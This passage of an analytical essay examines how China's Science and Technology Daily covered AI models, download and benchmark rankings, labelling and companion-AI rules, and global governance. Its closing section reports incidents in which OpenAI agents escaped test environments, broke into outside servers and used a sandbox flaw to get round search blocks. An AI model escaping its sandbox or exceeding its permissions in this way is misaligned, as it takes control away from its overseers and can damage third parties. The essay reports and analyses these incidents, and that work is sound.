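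Wu and Cui worried about what low prices would do to companies that already had models, while Li objected to the cost of building so many. Ni, Wang and Ren came closer to Li's view in Global Times, citing analysts who thought that the products were too similar, that most companies had no workable business model and that a shake-out might be coming. No opinion piece against duplication has been found in Science and Technology Daily, but this is weak evidence of reluctance, given how much a daily newspaper prints. The newspaper did report favourably on applications, which Li preferred. Cui (2025), reporting from a technology summit in Fuzhou in April 2025, described AI assistants for doctors and for public services as signs that large models were moving quickly from basic technology to practical use.

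Whether the war was wasteful depends partly on whether anyone in 2023 could have picked the winners, and few people would have picked DeepSeek. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength lies in a changing group of dozens of developers, any of which may turn out to matter. In an October 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), the best Chinese models came from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, none of which is an internet giant like Baidu.

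The surviving companies' later specialisation lends some support to Li's argument, since it suggests that many companies had been doing the same work. By May 2026, according to the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2026) (China Electronics News), the survivors had narrowed their focus. Moonshot had dropped its video generation and its overseas consumer products to concentrate on programming and AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Zhipu had turned to government and corporate clients. DeepSeek was still cutting prices, including a 75 percent cut on its V4-Pro model.

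### DeepSeek in the paper

DeepSeek became famous abroad in January 2025 with R1, a model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone could download and adapt. Developers usually call such models open source, though "open-weight" is more exact because most of their makers do not release the training data.

On 22 February the English edition of Science and Technology Daily printed a tribute, *Open Source Propels Global AI Innovation* (Yu, 2025), under the label "Opinion". The web version, posted four days later, has the same text under "Insight", so the "Insight" label does not guarantee news reporting.

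Yu credits DeepSeek with opening up AI to the world. The best evidence in the piece is that Ruangguru, an Indonesian education company, had switched its chatbot to DeepSeek. Its technology chief said the lower cost let the chatbot remember much more of each student's work. R1 had also passed 10 million downloads.

Other claims are weaker. Yu compares a training cost of $5.57 million for DeepSeek-V3 with a billion dollars for "ChatGPT-4", but gives no source for the billion. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its figure covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Yu also praises open models for "significant transparency and accountability". Published weights let people run and study a model, but they do not reveal what it was trained on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of downloads going to models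 with disclosed training data fell from 79.3 percent in 2022 to 39 percent in 2025, as open-weight models spread.

The enthusiasm lasted until the end of the year, when the paper, other media and a group of academicians chose China's ten leading science stories. Yu (2025), in *Science and Technology Daily Releases 2025 Top Sci-tech News*, listed R1 first. But looking back in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote that nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work, and that only newer models such as Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding jobs that had made Anthropic rich. Their claim about R1 is exaggerated if Ruangguru's account is right.

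### "Lead Global Innovation"

Science and Technology Daily made its boldest claim on 27 May 2026, when it published Qi Liming's "Chinese Large Models Lead Global Innovation". The only person in the article is Yang Zhilin, founder and chief executive of Moonshot, and Qi's example of a successful model is Moonshot's Kimi.

Qi reports that China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, over a thousand times as many as two years before, and that generative AI had more than 600 million users, or 42.8 percent of the population. That averages about 230,000 tokens per user per day, more than half the length of the *Xinhua Dictionary*. Few people read or write nearly that much, so most of the tokens must come from software that calls models automatically. The price cuts of 2024 probably contributed to this heavy use, which is weak evidence of how good the models are.

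The word "lead" in Qi's headline could refer to downloads, the quality of open models or the quality of all models, and the evidence differs for each.

Qi is right that Chinese open models came first in downloads in 2025. In July 2026, Cui wrote in the paper's Chinese edition that they had made up 17.1 percent of global downloads "over the past year", the highest share in the world (*中国智慧闪耀全球人工智能治理*, 2026). The same figure is in Longpre and colleagues' study of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It covers only models created between August 2024 and August 2025, so Cui's "past year" had ended eleven months earlier. State media had used the number since at least November 2025, in CGTN's *China overtakes U.S. in global open-source AI model market* (2025). China was first among countries, ahead of the United States with 15.8 percent, but users with no affiliation had 33.8 percent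 and international or online groups had 23.8 percent.

Even so, the old number probably understates the Chinese position, and Cui could have made a stronger case with newer data. The country shares appear to count downloads by the uploader's country, and the ten most downloaded models in that period included versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Wan 2.1 that other groups had repackaged. Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 percent for the year to spring 2026. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that by February 2026 developers were basing 70 percent of new adaptations on Chinese models, up from 10 percent in November 2023.

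Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, but other measures show a similar pattern. On OpenRouter, a service that connects programmers to many models, Chinese models handled 72.7 percent of the tokens going to open models in January 2026, according to *The ATOM Report*. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's users are unrepresentative. Its volumes can also be small. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports software entrepreneur Dax Raad's estimate that a single rack of Nvidia servers could have handled nearly all of OpenRouter's DeepSeek traffic on one day in October.

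Qi's statement that overseas research institutions study Chinese models also has some support. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at research papers that use only one family of models and found that Chinese models accounted for 60.5 percent of the open-weight use. Alibaba's Qwen alone made up almost half. However, the 60.5 percent figure also covers papers by researchers in China.

China also leads in the quality of open models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model, one with private weights, first matched each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

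Across all models, China does not lead. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis rebuilt its overall index so that 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are hard for developers to train for. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 58 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 46. Kimi came first on one of the nine tests, which covers work in a computer terminal, but on a test of scientific research tasks it scored 34 percent against 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

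By early December the gap had widened. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, noted in the commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先?* that the top ten no longer included any Chinese models. Kimi was twelfth with 47 points, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65.

Qi Liming could not have known any of this in May, and Chinese models did better on the older tests. Under the previous version of the index, the same Kimi ranked fourth with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the best open model trailed the leader by only 3 points. On those tests, the article's claim that Chinese models can "rival the world's best" was defensible. VnExpress reports that Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, now thinks the old index rated them too highly. But American models led even on the old index. Qi's headline is true only of open models, and the article doesn't say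 so.

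## The paper on AI rules after 2023

Seven weeks after Qi wrote that Chinese models lead global innovation, Cui made a comparable claim about Chinese regulation in an article whose title means roughly "Chinese wisdom shines in global AI governance". It appeared on 17 July 2026, the day the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai. It has three parts, on openness, domestic rules and cooperation between states, and each takes its theme from a statement by Xi Jinping.

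The part on openness is mostly a list of exports. Rescuers used a translation system built on DeepSeek after the earthquake in Myanmar, a Chinese power-grid model helps inspect Brazil's network, and Huawei has equipped South African railways. Cui argues that cheap, open models lower the cost of entry for smaller countries. The claim about regulation comes between this part and the part on cooperation, which lists China's diplomatic proposals.

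### Four layers

Cui describes a "four-in-one" system (四位一体) in which law is the foundation, policy gives direction, standards provide support and supervision makes the rest effective. Science and Technology Daily (2025) had used the same label for regulation, public safety, cyberspace and emergency response in *Establishing a Multi-Party Co-Governance Pattern*, an opinion piece from September 2025.

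Cui cites three laws, the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, none of which is specifically about AI. Ministries and regulators issue the rules that deal with AI directly. Cui names the rules on deep synthesis (media that software has made or altered), the Interim Measures, the rules on face recognition, and the newest rules, on human-like AI services. In 2023, Gong presented the Interim Measures as "China's solution". Three years later, Cui lists them among the other rules and does not describe what they require.

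This piecemeal method is deliberate. Cui calls it "small, fast and flexible" lawmaking (小快灵), and Zhang Linghan's *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) also describes rapid, targeted responses to concrete problems instead of a single overarching law.

Wu Shenkuo, a law professor at Beijing Normal University, told Cui that China's system gives development and safety equal weight. Wu was repeating the official formula, which describes the rules' aims, so his statement is not evidence of what they achieve. The formula still allows one goal to come first. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which the standards committee TC260 published in September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, repeats the formula and in the same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

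Wu said only that a system of filing, security assessment and grading had "initially" taken shape. Cui goes further, saying without citing anyone that the system offers the world an institutional model to learn from, but names no country that has copied it. The one foreign official in the article, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, praises China's contribution to narrowing digital divides, training people and sharing the benefits of AI, but does not mention Chinese rules in the words Cui quotes.

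The English version, *China's Vision Shines in Global AI Governance* (Wang and Cui, 2026), leaves out Xi's statements and the rules on human-like AI but keeps the claim that China offers an example. The claim appears without attribution shortly after Wu's quotation, so a reader could easily take it for the professor's opinion.

### Labels for AI content

Cui does not mention the labelling rules, although they are China's most direct answer to convincing fakes. The CAC and three other bodies announced them in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September that year. 央视网, the website of the state broadcaster CCTV, explained that there are two kinds of label. Visible labels are text, sound or graphics that people can notice, and hidden labels are stored in the file's data, where software can read them.

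Platforms that spread content then have to check it:

- If the file's metadata carries a hidden label, the platform adds a notice that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no hidden label but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, the notice says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice says that it is suspected to be.

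App stores must also ask developers whether an app generates content, and if so check its labelling materials.

The labelling system works best with people who don't want to deceive. A fraudster can strip out the metadata and declare nothing, which leaves the platform to rely on detection. Even a correct label only shows how someone made a video, and a genuine video with a false caption doesn't need one. *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位*, a legal article in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, also criticises the rules for overlapping duties, inconsistent compliance standards and a lack of remedies. The lack of remedies matters to anyone whose own work a platform wrongly marks as suspected AI.

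### Artificial companions

The Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interactive Services, to use the paper's English name, address a different danger, that of people becoming emotionally dependent on a machine. According to a translation published by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), the CAC and four other bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. They cover services to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that sustain emotional interaction over time. The science ministry, which co-issued the 2023 rules, did not co-issue these measures or the labelling rules.

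*New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026) lists the main prohibitions for the newspaper's English readers. Providers may not encourage suicide or self-harm, humour users until they become dependent, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions. The article also reports what the rules encourage, including companionship for the elderly and home-grown chips. The only expert in the article, the law dean Chen Liang, expects the rules to lead companies to make healthier products instead of trying to keep users hooked.

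The Chinese edition covered the drawbacks in more detail. A week before the rules took effect, Cui's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) reported that two of China's best-known chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, would withdraw their agent functions on 15 July. Users had created many custom agents with set personalities and long memories. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Cui that those two features make it easy for users to feel they are talking to a real person. The new rules forbid virtual partners and relatives for minors, and require platforms to recognise users in extreme distress or at risk of heavy financial loss and intervene where necessary.

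Huang Wenhong, of a state research institute for the electronics industry, said the rules were not "stepping on the brakes" but "installing guardrails". In April 2023 Xiao Youdan had praised the draft rules on generative AI by comparing them to brakes. By 2026 the paper's experts preferred a metaphor that did not suggest slowing down.

It does not fit the news Cui was reporting. Sang said that agents for customer service, study or office work fall outside the new rules, yet the two platforms were withdrawing the whole function. Doubao called the change only a product adjustment, so the link with the rules is an inference, though the shared date strongly supports it. Perhaps the platforms decided that separating companions from office assistants was not worth the trouble. Huang admitted that the rules would raise compliance costs in the short term and squeeze out some low-quality agents. The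 withdrawal is the clearest case in the paper's coverage of a Chinese AI rule taking something away from users, and Cui deserves credit for reporting it before the rules took effect.

In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) welcome the rules but find them imprecise. They argue that the central concepts need better definitions, that the rules don't make clear which companies they regulate, and that the rules sort vulnerable users by a single standard. They would add the user's mental condition to that standard and require a risk test in advance. Neither of the *Science and Technology Daily* articles includes such criticism.

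### What the authorities enforce

Cui's July account of the four-part system contains no enforcement figures. *7亿用户之后* (2026), an October report in the telecommunications newspaper 人民邮电报, gives some. By September 2026, a CAC campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million illegal items and acted against over 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. In the first half of the year, police handled more than 170 cases of rumours made with AI tools and punished over 190 people. That is little more than one person per case, which suggests the rumours came more from individuals than from organised networks.

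These figures show that the authorities have the staff and the will to remove a great deal of content, but not how often a regulator delayed a model or found it unsafe. The report lists false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors among the campaign's published cases. It does not break down the 5.61 million, so readers cannot tell how much was fraud and how much was politically unwelcome.

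A separate campaign by the broadcasting regulator is easier to interpret. It targets "AI remakes", videos that make classic novels, historical dramas and revolutionary films vulgar or comic. In September alone, major platforms removed nearly 13,000 videos and took action against more than 30 accounts. Some of this protects the original works, but the stated offence is distorting their spirit, and enforcing that for works about the revolution is political censorship.

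He Bo, director of an internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, agrees with Cui that the legal framework is basically in place. But in an interview that Yuan and Zhao (2026) published as *AI自作主张，未经授权行为频发*, He Bo said the core problem is now putting the existing rules into effect, and pointed to gaps in civil liability and inconsistent standards in the courts. Companies may have "stable expectations", as Cui writes, about what to file, but they have less reason to be sure what happens if an agent causes damage.

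A foreign assessment is more favourable to Cui's idea of a model for others, though within limits. Zheng Youde (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, summarises the case Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment makes for cooperation between China and the United States. In this summary, China has experience to offer in filing, testing, standards and labelling, while the United States is stronger in evaluating the most advanced models, in alignment and in safety controls. On this view, other governments could usefully study Chinese procedures for services that millions of people use, but China would be among those learning how to handle the dangers of the most capable systems.

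### Proposals for the world

The paper returned to global governance several times that July. Two days after Cui's article, Science and Technology Daily's *Steering AI to Better Serve Global Development and Enhance Human Well-being* (2026) explained Xi's speech at the conference. It is bylined "Staff Reporters" and argues in the paper's own voice, so it is closer to an institutional position than anything by Cui or Gong. It summarises Xi's four proposals as openness and innovation, awareness of risk so that AI stays "secure and controllable", exchange between civilisations, and better global governance.

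The piece also reports that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, now formally existed, with its headquarters in Shanghai. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and set up centres for applying AI with six regional and international groups, including the African Union, ASEAN and BRICS. Shared among a hundred countries, 5,000 places would be ten per country per year. That could help a small ministry, but it will not close the divide the article describes. The reporters do not say what powers the new organisation has or whether it will set any rules.

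On 29 July, Qi (2026) cited foreign opinion in *Jointly Advancing AI for Shared Prosperity*, much as Gong had done in 2023. According to Qi, several international media outlets had reported that AI innovation had entered "an unprecedented period of vitality" and that China was improving global governance. The first claim is almost word for word what the staff reporters had written in explaining Xi's speech ten days earlier. The foreign outlets may have been reporting the speech, in which case Qi was quoting China's own view.

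An international standard is a better test of whether others will follow China. In November Xinhua reported that China and several other countries had drafted a guide to handling the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and deliberate corruption of models, and called it the first proposal of its kind. Global Times was enthusiastic in an opinion piece, *生成式AI风险治理有了"中国方案"* (2026), but conceded that the text still had to go through the international procedure and that wide adoption would depend on open drafting and reasonable costs.

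### Beyond privacy and bias

The risks Cui names in the July article, privacy and algorithmic bias, are real and were familiar in 2023. Cui does not mention censorship, the use of capable models for cyberattacks, or the possibility that people lose control of an AI system.

The paper did give these subjects some coverage. Its opinion piece of September 2025, still available in English on a government website, warns of deepfakes and increasingly frequent AI-driven cyberattacks. It also has a heading on "uncontrollability", but the word refers to models that nobody can fully explain, that attackers can trick and that make things up. The piece calls such risks "stage-specific challenges" that better technology will solve.

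The paper openly recommends using reinforcement learning, training that rewards preferred answers, to build "core socialist values" into models. It also recommends stronger content review as an outer safeguard. The two English articles of 2023 left those values out. The paper lists building them in as a safety technique, alongside defences against hacking and hallucination.

Later in July, after Cui's article appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, which made loss of control hard to ignore. Writing on the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, Zhong Yan (2026) treated the incident as proof of a real danger in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* and blamed America's market-led policy. Cui could not have known about the incident, but the idea of losing control of AI was hardly new at the Shanghai conference.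 Zhong recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, had put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent at the same conference a year earlier.

Science and Technology Daily covered the matter at length that autumn. Hu Dingkun (2026), in *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (roughly, "With loss-of-control incidents so frequent, does AI need to slow down?"), described how an OpenAI agent was looking for the author of a blog post. After its search tool found nothing and Google and Bing blocked it, the agent used a flaw in its isolated environment to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 12 minutes, and the company later paused training of its newest model.

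Hu reports the argument about a slowdown fairly, with Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei on one side and Nvidia's Jensen Huang on the other, and concludes that it seems unwise either to neglect safety or to worry about it too much. But every company and institution in the dispute is American. Hu does not ask whether Chinese agents could do the same, or which Chinese rule would apply if they did. Tang's opinion piece of February 2023 did not ask these questions about Ernie Bot either.

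By then, Framework 3.0 offered an official answer to the second question. It has a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. But the framework is guidance, not binding law, according to 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview on state television's news service. Wen Yuheng, the legal scholar interviewed, expects regulators to use it as a yardstick anyway. Hu Naying, who works on AI safety at CAICT, wrote in *AI越界警示* (2026) that Chinese evaluation still needs work on the development stage, high-risk autonomous abilities and monitoring after release.

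In November Cui did write about loss of control in a Chinese setting. Cui's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) reports on a pact that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and 17 other organisations launched to help AI agents from different companies work together. The dangers it lists include agents that exceed their permissions, leak private data or even escape control. The signatories promise risk assessments, monitoring and a cut-off for abnormal behaviour. Wu Hequan, the engineer who in 2023 advised companies not to chase chatbots, told Cui that agents are harder to govern than ordinary apps because they learn, change and call on other agents. Wu wanted checks before an agent acts, an audit while it works and a trail of evidence afterwards.

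This account of safety is much more concrete than the one the same reporter wrote in July, probably because the earlier article was written for a diplomatic conference and the later one explained a technical agreement to people who might have to use it. Even so, Cui begins with why agents should be connected and ends with how to make them cheaper for industry. The pact is voluntary, and Cui mentions no penalty for a company that breaks it.
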